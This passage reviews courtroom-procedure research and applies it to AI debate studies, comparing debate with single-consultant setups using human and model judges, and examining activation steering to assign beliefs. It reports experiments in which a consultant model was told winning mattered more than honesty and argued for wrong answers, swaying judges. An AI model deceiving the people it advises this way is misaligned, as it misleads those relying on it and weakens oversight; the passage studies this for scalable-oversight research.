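Schünemann and Bandilla's *Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions* (1989) discusses this work along with other German and American simulations. "Perseverance" means that information which first seemed crucial tends to keep its influence after it turns out to be useless. In some of the simulations, a witness incriminated the defendant and cross-examination then showed that the statement was wrong or worthless. Such perseverance would be a problem under either procedure, since a passive judge also hears the accusation before anyone discredits it.

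Damaška had asked for a test with an active judge, real facts to find and a known truth. These simulations come closer to that than the 1972 experiment did, because the participants had to deal with testimony that could be false, and the researchers considered how actively the judge ran the trial. The judges who read the file may have convicted more often because they knew more, as an investigation may turn up good evidence that comes out less fully in court. Their higher conviction rate therefore doesn't show that the file made them less accurate. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter could use a case with a known answer and a file containing only what the witnesses will also say at trial.

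Schünemann and Bandilla concluded that a judge should ideally run the trial actively but know nothing about the case beforehand. Neither the German nor the American system works like this. Damaška would have doubted that such a judge could do her job, since he thought it exceedingly hard to ask meaningful questions without prior knowledge.

She could get some of that knowledge during the trial, by letting the witness tell his story and the lawyers question him before she asks her own questions. Italy moved in this direction with its 1989 code, as Weigend (2003) describes in *Is the Criminal Process About Truth?* The parties present the evidence, and the presiding judge may then ask further questions. The court can also introduce its own evidence. In principle, the trial court doesn't know what the investigators found.

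In practice, Italian courts have broadly interpreted the exceptions that admit earlier transcripts, so more and more of the investigation reaches the trial. Weigend, a German law professor, warns that a mixed system can combine the faults of both models, with a one-sided investigation by police and prosecutors followed by a contest between unequal parties. A judge who questions witnesses only after the lawyers finish may also hear testimony that the lawyers have already influenced.

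### From irrelevant details to further inquiry

The psychologist Eric Rassin tested how judges' belief in a suspect's guilt relates to what they want investigated next. His participants were 105 professional criminal judges in the Netherlands, which has no lay judges. Each studied a case file, said how convinced they were that the suspect was guilty, and decided what further investigation they wanted. The file came in two versions, which differed only in details with no value as evidence, such as the seriousness of the crime and the suspect's facial appearance.

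These details affected how convinced the judges were and how much they preferred further investigation that would confirm guilt. This resembles the sequence Fuller described, in which an early theory guides the inquiry. The study also partly gets around the problem of not knowing whether the suspect was guilty, because the details were irrelevant and the two groups should have been equally convinced either way.

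We can be less sure that the judges' belief caused their choice of investigation. The seriousness of a crime might change what a judge wants to investigate without changing her view of the suspect. Researchers could separate the two effects by changing judges' beliefs with real evidence while keeping the crime the same. The judges also worked from paper, with no witness to answer them, so the study tested what they chose to investigate but not how they would interpret the findings. It also doesn't show that opposed lawyers would have corrected them.

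### Do professionals resist better than lay people?

Rassin's results show that legal training and experience don't make a judge immune to irrelevant material, though they may make her less vulnerable to it than other people.

The clearest comparison between professionals and lay people is *From devil's advocate to crime fighter* (Lidén, Gräns and Juslin, 2019), in which Swedish prosecutors and 60 students of law and psychology did the same task. The prosecutors were able to act as their own devil's advocate before deciding whether to charge a suspect, and their assessments during the decision were reasonably balanced. After they pressed charges, they became more inclined to confirm guilt. When the suspect was under arrest, the students were more inclined to confirm guilt before, during and after the decision.

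So the professionals did better until they had committed themselves. Judges also commit themselves before a verdict, for example when they order a defendant's detention. A judge who has done so might later convict because she wants to stand by her ruling, or because she takes the detention as a sign that the evidence is strong. Handing the trial to a colleague removes the first reason, but not the second if the colleague knows about the detention.

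The prosecutors' change after charging does not clearly support the first reason, because their job had changed as well. A prosecutor who has pressed charges is expected to argue for them in court, while a judge who orders detention is still supposed to be neutral. Experiments on detention therefore need to compare judges who made the ruling themselves with judges who only know that someone else made it.

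Lay people also respond to only some kinds of prejudicial information. In online experiments with 1,432 participants in the United States, Engel, Golder and Rahal tested two kinds of evidence that courts often exclude. Information about the defendant's earlier crimes never made a guilty judgment significantly more likely. Evidence from an unauthorized wiretap had a strong effect, which the researchers were able to reduce but not eliminate.

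The two studies used different cases and different information, so they don't show that Dutch judges are more easily biased than American lay people. A wiretap can also be good evidence of guilt, and people who find it convincing may be reasoning well about what happened, even though the law requires them to ignore it. The same can't be said of people swayed by irrelevant details about a suspect's face.

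The rules of the trial may matter as much as the person judging. Judges in continental systems have to explain their verdicts in writing, and a higher court can review the explanation. Weigend considers this a strong incentive to reason carefully and contrasts it with the American jury, which gives no reasons, though he admits that his argument is theoretical. Damaška noted a more sceptical view, that written reasons can be a rationalization in which the judge neatly separates the facts from the law after already deciding. Rassin's design could be used to test whether giving written reasons makes a difference, by requiring only half the judges to justify their conclusions in writing.

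A jury never learns about much of the evidence that a court excludes, but a judge sitting alone may have to read that evidence to exclude it and then put it out of her mind.

### What a judge can learn by asking

An active judge can ask about things that nobody else in the courtroom wants to discuss, which is an advantage even if she is no less biased than a passive one. Weigend gives the example of a defendant with a mental illness. The defendant may keep quiet about it because of the stigma, and the prosecutor because it could lead to an acquittal. In an adversarial trial, the issue would then normally go unexamined, but a German court has to investigate the defendant's mental state on its own initiative. It may still fail if he refuses to cooperate, depending on whether it can order a psychiatric examination.

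Opposed advocates give no protection here, because each brings out only the facts that help their own side. An active judge may also have more time to follow up a doubt. Weigend points out that a trial without a jury can more easily continue on another day, so a court that finds a gap in the evidence may be able to fill it.

The economist Gordon Tullock made a broader argument for judge-led procedure. *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*, by the law professor Todd Zywicki, describes it. Tullock imagined an American case in which each side provides 45 percent of the resources and the government 10 percent. If one side is in the right, 55 percent goes towards the correct result and 45 percent towards the wrong one. In his imagined European case, the government provides 90 percent and each side 5, so 95 percent goes towards the correct result. He accepted that his preference for European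 courts was "more a matter of feeling" than of statistics.

The calculation assumes that everything the judge spends brings her closer to the truth. If she has settled on a false theory, much of her 90 percent will go into confirming it, and the party who is right will have only 5 percent to spend on correcting her. Tullock's argument is strongest when the judge has no leaning or is good at noticing when she is wrong.

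German law gives the parties some means of correcting the judge. They can offer their own evidence, which the court may refuse to hear only on narrow grounds. But Weigend reports that German parties often leave the work to the court, in which case nobody may notice what the judge has missed. An appeal court may not notice either. As Zywicki explains, the record of an adversarial case usually includes the evidence that a disappointed party wanted to introduce, even if the trial judge excluded it. Evidence that an inquisitorial judge never looked for is much harder to review.

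Zywicki also writes that experiments suggest inquisitorial judges stop searching once they think they know enough to decide. This is plausible and resembles Lind and colleagues' explanation of why court-centred students stopped buying facts in 1973. But those students did not have to give a verdict, and a judge who does may want to search longer.

### Experiments with a hidden fact

To find out which procedure is more accurate, researchers need to know the truth of the dispute, and they can't rely on the parties to tell them whether the procedure found it. Sevier (2014), in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, found that litigants' views of how much truth and justice an adversarial system provides depended heavily on the outcome of their dispute, while their views of an inquisitorial system did not.

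Economists have compared the two procedures by creating disputes whose hidden facts they know. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) reports a series of these experiments run over several years. In one version the parties controlled the proceedings, and in the other the judge did. The researchers measured how often the hidden facts came out and how accurate the decisions were.

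Judge-led procedure did better when the information was "private", but party-led procedure did better when it was "correlated". Information is correlated, roughly, when one side has some idea of what the other side knows.

Suppose a man sells a car with faulty brakes and hides the fault. If the buyer has no idea what was wrong, the information is private, and he can ask about it no better than the judge can. If his mechanic noticed a worn part, the information is correlated, and the buyer can ask a precise question that the judge may never think of. This probably explains why party-led procedure does better when information is correlated. When information is private, the judge may do better because she can question both sides without first guessing whom the answer will help.

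These experiments contradict Zywicki's claim that adversarial procedure is especially effective at uncovering private information. He cites the 1973 study, but in that study neither student had to uncover information the other was hiding. Block and colleagues tested the question more directly and found that questioning by the judge worked better.

Of the studies in this section, their study comes closest to what Damaška wanted. It has an active decision maker, facts for her to discover and a truth to check the result against. It doesn't test Fuller's claim, though, because it mainly compared kinds of information, not judges with and without an earlier leaning. To test both at once, researchers would have to give some judges a misleading file and see whether those who controlled the questioning recovered from it less often than those who listened to the parties.

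Sometimes neither procedure uncovers the decisive fact, and the judge has to decide without it. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) found that adversarial decision makers were more likely to divide the disputed amount equally in these cases.

Whether that is a good decision depends on how one measures error. Suppose an entire $100 stake belongs to one of the parties. An equal split is always wrong by $50. A judge who awards everything to the party she thinks more likely to be right, and who picks correctly with probability *p*, is wrong by 100(1 − *p*) dollars on average, so she does better than the split whenever *p* is above one half. If we square the errors to give large ones more weight, the split scores 2,500 and the all-or-nothing award averages 10,000(1 − *p*), so she should choose a side only if *p* is above three quarters.

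A preference for splitting may therefore be sensible caution, but it may also come from hearing two confident, opposite accounts. Weigend argued that if the prosecution's account is largely true and the defence can only confuse matters, a procedure that tends to balance the two versions may lead the court away from the truth.

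## Human judges with prior beliefs in AI debates

The judge of an AI debate also hears two confident, opposing accounts and often can't check either. Researchers usually test whether debate helps the judge by comparing it with consultancy, a different comparison from the one Thibaut, Walker and Lind made in 1972.

### What consultancy leaves out

| Condition | Who presents | What the judge hears |
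|---|---|---|
| 1972, two advocates | Two partisans | Facts for both sides |
| 1972, single presenter | One neutral reader | The same facts for both sides |
| AI debate | Two partisans | Arguments for both answers |
| Consultancy | One partisan | Arguments for one answer |

A win for debate over consultancy does not replicate the 1972 result, because debate adds a second set of arguments as well as a second advocate. Suppose a consultant argues that cloth masks work as well as surgical ones and cites the one experiment that favours cloth masks. In a debate, the opponent would cite the experiments that favoured surgical masks. The judge would probably answer more accurately, even if her prior belief influenced her as much as before.

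A closer match to the 1972 control would be a single AI system that neutrally presents the case for both answers. No study appears to have compared such a system with debate while measuring judges' prior beliefs and using questions with known answers, but two studies come close.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, compared two ways to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. One was a debate among several AI personas, and the other was a retrieval system that showed people material from two stances. The debate did not change people's beliefs more than the retrieval system did, according to a summary by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. But it gave some protection to people with a strong tendency towards the bias. This is a little like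 the 1972 pattern, where the form of the hearing made a difference mainly for students who expected guilt. The topics were controversial issues, so the study can't show whether the debate made anyone more accurate.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used claims with known answers. Some participants read ChatGPT's explanation of why a claim was true or false, and others read its cases for and against the claim side by side. When the single explanation was wrong, people who read it judged the claim correctly only 35 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those who saw both cases. When the explanation was correct, seeing both cases lowered accuracy from 87 to 73 percent. Reading both sides from one source therefore made people rely less on ChatGPT's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The study had only 16 people in each condition,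 and it did not include a live debate or measure participants' prior beliefs.

Most earlier research on debate did not measure judges' leanings. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. As Carro and colleagues recount, experiments in 2022 found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used a similar task, and its human judges reached 88 percent accuracy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, used language models as judges instead of people and added a baseline in which the judge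 answered without help. That baseline shows how often judges are right without a debate, but not whether a debate overcomes an individual judge's leaning. Human judges in the reading tasks are also unlikely to have many prior beliefs about passages they have never read.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half of the judges had mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

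The researchers selected 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One was that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. For each claim, the judge first said whether she thought it was true and how confident she was. She then questioned either two debaters or one consultant over three rounds, if she wished, and answered again at the end. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite web pages, including pages of misinformation, but the judge could not read them. The consultant argued for the right answer in about half the sessions. The researchers told it that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

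There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Judges | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after | Debate: before | Debate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4 | 60.0 | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| Mainstream | 63.4 | 55.9 | 64.2 | 71.1 |
| Sceptical | 59.3 | 64.3 | 62.0 | 69.0 |

Rahman and colleagues report that final accuracy was 15.2 percent higher after debate than after consultancy for mainstream judges, and 4.7 percent higher for sceptics. Both groups gained about 7 points over their initial accuracy after debate. After consultancy, however, mainstream judges lost 7.5 points and sceptics gained 5.

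The paper gives two conflicting p-values for the 4.7-point difference among sceptics. The main text gives 0.2, which is not statistically significant, while a figure caption gives a value below 0.01, which would be. The value of 0.2 is much more plausible, because chance could easily produce a difference of that size with about 220 sessions in each condition.

Debate's clearest advantage over consultancy was in preventing harmful reversals, where a judge starts with the right answer and ends with the wrong one. Among mainstream judges, these occurred in 8.6 percent of debate sessions and 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions. These judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one in about 15 percent of sessions in both formats, so debate's whole advantage for them came from helping them keep right answers.

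The same is roughly true across all judges. The published percentages imply that judges who started with the right answer kept it in 85 percent of debates and 69 percent of consultancies. Judges who started with the wrong answer ended with the right one in 45 percent of debates and 46 percent of consultancies.

Judges who were confident in a wrong answer were the hardest to correct. In debates, 33 percent of them switched to the right answer, compared with 62 percent of judges who were wrong but not very confident. Consultancy corrected 42 percent of the confident group, but the difference between consultancy and debate was not significant.

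### What one-sided advice did

The next table divides the consultancy sessions by whether the judge and the consultant started on the same side. The last three columns give the percentage of judges who were right at the end.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | All | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3 | 39.5 | 60.9 |
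| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9 | 9.3 | 27.7 |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 72.1 |

Rahman and colleagues write that judges often resisted a consultant who disagreed with them, but judges switched to the consultant's answer in about 60 percent of such sessions. *When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge* mentions a similar tendency among model judges to side with the only speaker.

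When the consultant argued against a right answer, mainstream judges kept it only 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.9 percent for sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust an AI system that cites sources, but the study did not test this. Some of the persuasion may also have been rhetorical, an effect that *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) investigates in debates with human judges.

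The comparison also depends heavily on the consultant's honesty. Judges were right about 84 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Their average accuracy was about 60 percent because the researchers had the consultant argue for each about equally often. If it argued for the right answer *q* percent of the time and judges responded in the same way, their accuracy would be 37 + 0.47*q* percent, which exceeds the 70 percent they reached with debate once *q* is above about 70. Debate is therefore the better choice when a single adviser is often wrong or deceptive, or when nobody knows how reliable that adviser is. People who already have a fairly reliable adviser might do worse by switching to debate.

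The comparison itself has a more serious problem. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful as a group and had already practised on several claims with an AI system that was often wrong.

These judges didn't know much more about COVID-19, since their accuracy before the debates was less than 2 points higher. But careful, experienced judges may be harder to talk out of a right answer, and debate's advantage was that judges abandoned fewer right answers. The researchers could partly check this by comparing the 51 judges' debates with the same judges' earlier consultancy sessions. To rule out the effect of practice as well, they would need a new experiment that randomly assigned which procedure each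 judge did first.

The evidence on harmful reversals is also less precise than 448 independent sessions would provide. Each judge completed several sessions, and some people are easier to persuade than others, but the significance test appears to treat every session as independent.

### Unfamiliar science and a low starting point

Carro and colleagues avoided some of these problems by giving each participant a single debate or consultation. They also chose subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, black holes and 3D-printed organs. They analysed the decisions of 507 people across five conditions.

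Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements on the same subject. In this example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, limiting an existing market. The false statement was that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. A person with the wrong general belief would find the false statement more natural.

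Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the debates and acted as the consultant. Each debater's arguments had to be consistent with the general statement behind its answer, so one could cite Concorde while the other had to argue that supersonic passenger travel had never really worked.

After a debate, the share of people who chose the true specific statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. After consultancy, it fell slightly, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The first change was statistically significant and the second was not. The results by general belief are in the appendix:

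| Condition | General belief | People | Right before (%) | Right after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Right | 47 | 61.7 | 70.2 |
| Debate | Wrong | 45 | 20.0 | 44.4 |
| Consultancy | Right | 48 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Consultancy | Wrong | 32 | 37.5 | 34.4 |

People with a wrong general belief gained the most from debate, but they were still wrong more often than right. None of the changes within these subgroups was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

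The debate group started 10 points lower than the consultancy group, mainly because its members with a wrong general belief did badly on the first question. A low start leaves more mistakes to correct, so it probably made the debate group's gain look larger. In that group, 19 of the 54 people who were wrong at first switched to the right answer, and 4 of the 38 who were right switched away from it. If the debate group had started at the consultancy group's accuracy and switched at the same rates, its accuracy would have risen to about 63 percent, a gain of 12 points instead of 16. By this estimate, the low start explains about a quarter of the gain.

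Two other groups also answered before and after reading a debate, and then discussed it with other judges. Accuracy rose from 52 to 63 percent in one group and from 50 to 54 percent in the other. Across all 324 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 percent. A gain of about 10 points is a better estimate than the 16 points in the main comparison.

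The low start also matters for consultancy. If people in the debate group had switched as often as those in consultancy, their accuracy would have risen from 41 to about 47 percent, which is 10 points below what they actually reached.

As in the COVID-19 study, debate's advantage was that it helped people who started out right keep their answer. Of these people, 11 percent gave up the right answer after a debate, compared with 44 percent after consultancy. Among those who started out wrong, 35 percent found the right answer after a debate and 41 percent after consultancy. The two studies agree on debate's advantage even though they used different models, subjects and ways of choosing judges. Carro and colleagues did not pick their debate judges for being thoughtful, so judge selection is less likely to explain the whole pattern in the COVID-19 study.

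The comparison still has weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe assigning people at random to specific subjects, but not to debate or consultancy, and average pay was about £17 an hour for debate and £11.50 for consultancy. Judges in the debate condition also read a finished transcript, while those in consultancy exchanged messages with the system. Some of the difference may therefore come from the judges' participation, because asking a persuasive consultant a question gives it a chance to answer the judge's particular doubt.

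Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether that person was right. Lower scores are better. Judges improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy, when they would have scored 0.25 by always reporting 50 percent confidence.

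Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they learned from a debate to a related question. Eighty-nine people read a debate on one subject and then answered a question about another within the same general topic. Their accuracy was 50.6 percent on the first question and 58.4 percent on the second. The researchers think the benefit transfers, but 58.4 percent was not significantly better than guessing, and the second question may have been easier.

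### Three judges voting

Courts often rely on several decision makers, and Carro and colleagues tested whether panels would do better than individuals. They formed 72 artificial panels of three people who had read the same debate and let the majority decide. The share of panels with the right answer rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. When votes were weighted by the judges' confidence, the share rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Both gains were significant.

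These panels did slightly better than individuals, which is roughly what we should expect from majority voting. If each of three independent judges is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For example, if each judge is right 59 percent of the time, the majority is right 63 percent of the time. But if each judge is right less than half the time, the majority is right even less often than a single judge.

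This is a problem for panels whose members share a wrong belief, because voting can cancel out individual mistakes but not a leaning that most members share. When most members had the right general belief, the majority was right 83 percent of the time after the debate. When most had the wrong one, the majority was right only 42 percent of the time after the debate, up from 19 percent before it.

In one condition, groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their confidence rose by about 5 points.

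### Did judges with opposite beliefs move closer together?

Thibaut, Walker and Lind wanted to know whether an expectation influenced the verdict less under one form of hearing than another. We can't answer that question for the COVID-19 study from accuracy alone. For example, a test might have ten claims, five whose right answers fit mainstream views and five whose right answers fit sceptical ones. If mainstream and sceptical judges simply followed their views, each group would be right on five claims, but the two groups would disagree on all ten.

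The two groups were almost equally accurate before the debates, at 64 and 62 percent, and afterwards, at 71 and 69 percent. Mainstream judges were 4 points ahead of sceptics before consultancy but did worse than them afterwards, so consultancy created the gap in the sceptics' favour. Rahman and colleagues suggest, because of this gap, that debate may equalize performance between people with different beliefs, but the groups in the debates were almost equal from the start.

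The interaction was not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that the ratio of mainstream judges' odds of being right to sceptics' odds was 1.55 times as high with debate as with consultancy. The 95 percent confidence interval, 0.87 to 2.74, included 1, which would mean no difference. The researchers could test whether judges' views had less influence after a debate by comparing how often each group called the same claim true.

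Carro and colleagues' design is better suited to the question. Their true specific statement always fitted the right general belief, and the false one always fitted the wrong belief, so the difference in accuracy between people who held the right belief and people who held the wrong one shows how strongly their answers followed their general beliefs.

| Difference in accuracy between people with right and wrong general beliefs | Before (points) | After (points) |
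|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 22.9 | 24.0 |
| Debate, main comparison | 41.7 | 25.8 |
| Debate, all three groups | 36.7 | 26.1 |

People with opposite beliefs moved closer together after a debate but not after consultancy. However, the final gap between them was about the same in both conditions. The 1972 researchers compared final decisions, and on that measure debate has no advantage over consultancy here.

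Neither way of comparing the two is entirely fair. Comparing only the final gaps ignores that the debate groups started further apart. Comparing the changes favours debate, because people with wrong beliefs had more mistakes left to correct. Even when we combine all three debate groups, the gap narrows by about 10 points, which is just short of significant on a simple test.

The 1972 experimenters created the expectation themselves. Carro and colleagues worked with beliefs that people already had, so to make the starting gaps roughly equal, they would need to randomly assign people within each belief group to debate or consultancy. They could also add the missing control with little extra work by turning each of their 200 written debates into a neutral summary that gives the same arguments for both answers in a single voice. If judges who read the summary relied on their prior beliefs as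 little as those who read the debate, the benefit would come from hearing both sides, and opposed advocates would add nothing.

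## Language models as judges of debates

Carro and colleagues could choose what a language model judge believed, which they couldn't do with human judges. They showed the same debates to judges with a true general belief and judges with a false one, which mostly solves the problem of unequal starting points. Model judges also matter in their own right because developers already use models to grade other models' answers during training, when there are far too many answers for people to read.

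### Three ways to give a model a leaning

Before reading any debate, models with no assigned belief answered correctly about 80 percent of the time, probably because their training data included the facts. The researchers therefore had to assign false beliefs to get enough judges who started out wrong.

The simplest way to give a judge a belief is to state it in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Researchers might tell a judge that it believes nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and that it should "respond authentically from this perspective". A second method adds a persona, a description of a person's religion, gender, politics and so on.

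The third method changes the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer as it processes text. The researchers had a model answer 50 science questions in the role of a character, such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying. They averaged the activations and subtracted the average for the model's ordinary answers. The difference is a direction, **v**, that represents the character. While the model judged a debate, they kept its activations, **h**, from falling below a minimum, τ, in that direction, by replacing **h** with

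**h** + **v** · max(τ − ⟨**h**, **v**⟩, 0),

where ⟨**h**, **v**⟩ measures how far **h** already points along **v**. If the minimum is 5 and the measure is 3, the method adds 2 units of **v**. If the measure is 6, it changes nothing.

In the 1972 experiment, the students drew their own conclusion from earlier cases and were free to drop it, and none of these methods closely reproduces that. A person's own belief also rests on something, such as what she has read or whom she trusts, whereas the system prompt contains no evidence for the belief and instructs the judge to stick to it. A model can therefore give the assigned answer without weighing the evidence any differently. To check for this, researchers could remove the instruction after the debate and ask the question again. If the model immediately returned to the right answer, it had probably only been following the instruction.

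Changing the activations avoids this problem because there is no instruction to obey, but it didn't work well alone. In two of the three small open models tested, only about 35 percent of the judges meant to hold the false belief chose the answer that fitted it. In the third, Gemma, even the judges with the true belief became less accurate than the unaltered model, so the method may have damaged the model's knowledge instead of changing its view. Across the three models, 58 percent of first answers matched the intended belief with this method, compared with 76 percent with the system prompt.

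The system prompt worked even better on the larger models, which started with a much stronger leaning than the human judges. About 87 percent of the models' first answers matched the assigned belief, compared with 67 percent for people.

### Claude Sonnet 4 in debate and consultancy

Carro and colleagues ran both debate and consultancy with only one model judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

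| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | True belief: before | True belief: after | False belief: before | False belief: after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 91.4 | 93.4 | 13.1 | 8.1 | 78 | 85 |
| Consultancy | 92.0 | 75.0 | 11.0 | 21.0 | 81 | 54 |

The gap between judges with true and false beliefs grew by 7 points in debate and shrank by 27 in consultancy, an interaction of 34 points. In the final answers alone, the gap was 31 points larger after debate than after consultancy. This is the reverse of the 1972 pattern.

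Most of the interaction comes from the 27-point drop in consultancy, which is far too large to be chance on a simple test that treats every judgment as independent. The 7-point growth in debate just misses significance on the same test.

The leaning lost influence because the judges often deferred to the only speaker, a consultant who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. If a judge adopts the consultant's answer, right or wrong, in a third of sessions and otherwise keeps its own, its accuracy moves a third of the way towards 50 percent. Judges who start at 92 percent should then end at 78, and judges who start at 11 should end at 24. The actual figures were 75 and 21. Overall accuracy fell from 51.5 to 48 percent.

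The neutral presenter of 1972 had no answer to push, so the reversal doesn't contradict the 1972 finding.

Showing the judge its own earlier answer may have helped to preserve its leaning, but it can't be the main reason debate didn't weaken it. The researchers repeated that answer after a debate but not after a consultancy, which may have encouraged the judge to be consistent. The published prompts for panel judges leave the earlier answer out. Yet in all seven sets of panel judges, five of them made up entirely of Claude Sonnet 4, a debate made judges with the true belief more accurate (by 4 to 8 points) and judges with the false belief less accurate (by 2 to 13 points).

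The final instructions may also have contributed, because the researchers told judges to use only their prior belief and the arguments, not their general knowledge. A judge that had resisted the false belief because of its general knowledge would then have to set that knowledge aside. This could widen the gap in debate, but the consultancy judges received the same instruction, so it doesn't explain the difference between the two conditions. Giving judges the final instructions without a transcript would show how much effect the instructions have on their own.

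Debate may also make it easier for the judge to answer as instructed, because the debaters' arguments showed which answer matched its assigned belief. The share of answers that matched that belief rose in both groups, from 91 to 93 percent in one and from 87 to 92 percent in the other. On a related question that the debaters hadn't discussed, the gap between the groups grew even more, from 74 to 91 points.

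The judges' confidence fits this account. Panel judges were 10 points more confident (on a 100-point scale) when their answer matched the assigned belief than when it didn't, but only 3.5 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Carro and colleagues accept that conflicting instructions may explain some of these results, since they asked the judges both to keep the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

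### Other models, and judges with no assigned belief

Four other commercial models judged the same debates with the same kind of system prompt:

| Judge | True belief: before | True belief: after | False belief: before | False belief: after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 | 99.5 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 70 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 | 94.9 | 17.7 | 26.8 | 72 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0 | 100.0 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 93 | 92 |
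| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 | 100.0 | 3.5 | 20.2 | 93 | 80 |

GPT-5.2 followed the same pattern as Claude Sonnet 4, but more strongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the opposite, and its overall accuracy rose from 50 to 60 percent, the largest gain for any model. Even so, four in five of its 198 judgments made with the false belief were wrong after the debate. Forty changed from wrong to right, but the only seven that were right before the debate all became wrong.

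The gap depends heavily on which model is the judge. Capability alone doesn't explain this, since GPT-4o is the oldest model in the table but corrected more false beliefs than GPT-5.2. Perhaps the models differ in how they resolve the two conflicting instructions. None of these four models judged a consultancy, so the evidence for the reversed interaction comes only from Claude Sonnet 4.

Judges with no assigned belief had little room to improve. Debate significantly raised accuracy only for GPT-5.2, from 85 to 90 percent. Gemini 3 Flash went from 93 to 96 percent, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent after debate and from 84 to 77 percent after consultancy, but only the drop after consultancy was significant. If these judges were also told not to rely on general knowledge, they were told to ignore what had made them accurate.

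The small open models did worse. With no assigned belief, accuracy fell after the debate from 74 to 63 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 68 to 59 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 72 to 48 percent for Gemma-3-4B, although only Gemma's drop was significant. Qwen was especially easy to mislead. When its system prompt contained the false belief, its accuracy fell from 45 percent before the debate to 14 percent after it.

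### A model that ignored a sympathetic defendant

Despite these results, a model does not always adopt a leaning it is told to have. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, found an exception when they gave GPT-4o an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges had to uphold or reverse, on appeal, a general's conviction for aiding war crimes.

The materials varied in whether an earlier appeal decision supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and in whether the defendant was a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation or one who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question, but in the regression results the human judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the unsympathetic man's conviction. GPT-4o was 6 points less likely to uphold it, a difference that could easily be due to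 chance, and it tended to follow the precedent instead. When the precedent supported upholding the sympathetic defendant's conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, while the human judges did so only 40 percent of the time.

Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and instructed the model to take it into account. GPT-4o still showed no significant sympathy effect. In many of its explanations, it mentioned the defendant's good works but dismissed them as irrelevant. Oddly, the precedent no longer affected its decisions.

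An instruction is therefore not enough to show that a model has the leaning, so researchers need to measure it before the hearing, as Carro and colleagues did. The instructions weren't equivalent, though, because a judge told to "take sympathy into account" can still decide that sympathy should count for nothing, whereas an assigned belief about supersonic aircraft implies a particular answer.

The study has some limits as evidence about judging. The 25 runs in each condition are repeated draws from one model, GPT-4o, not 25 separate judges. The model read summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the full texts were too long. Every version of the case included briefs from both sides, so the experiment doesn't test whether the form of presentation matters.

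GPT-4o responded to a precedent without being told what to believe, which suggests a better way to repeat the 1972 experiment with models. An experimenter could show a model a series of earlier cases in which similar conduct was unlawful, then present the balanced facts of the tavern fight through one neutral reader or two advocates. The model would form its expectation from the cases, as the students did.

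### Which argument comes first

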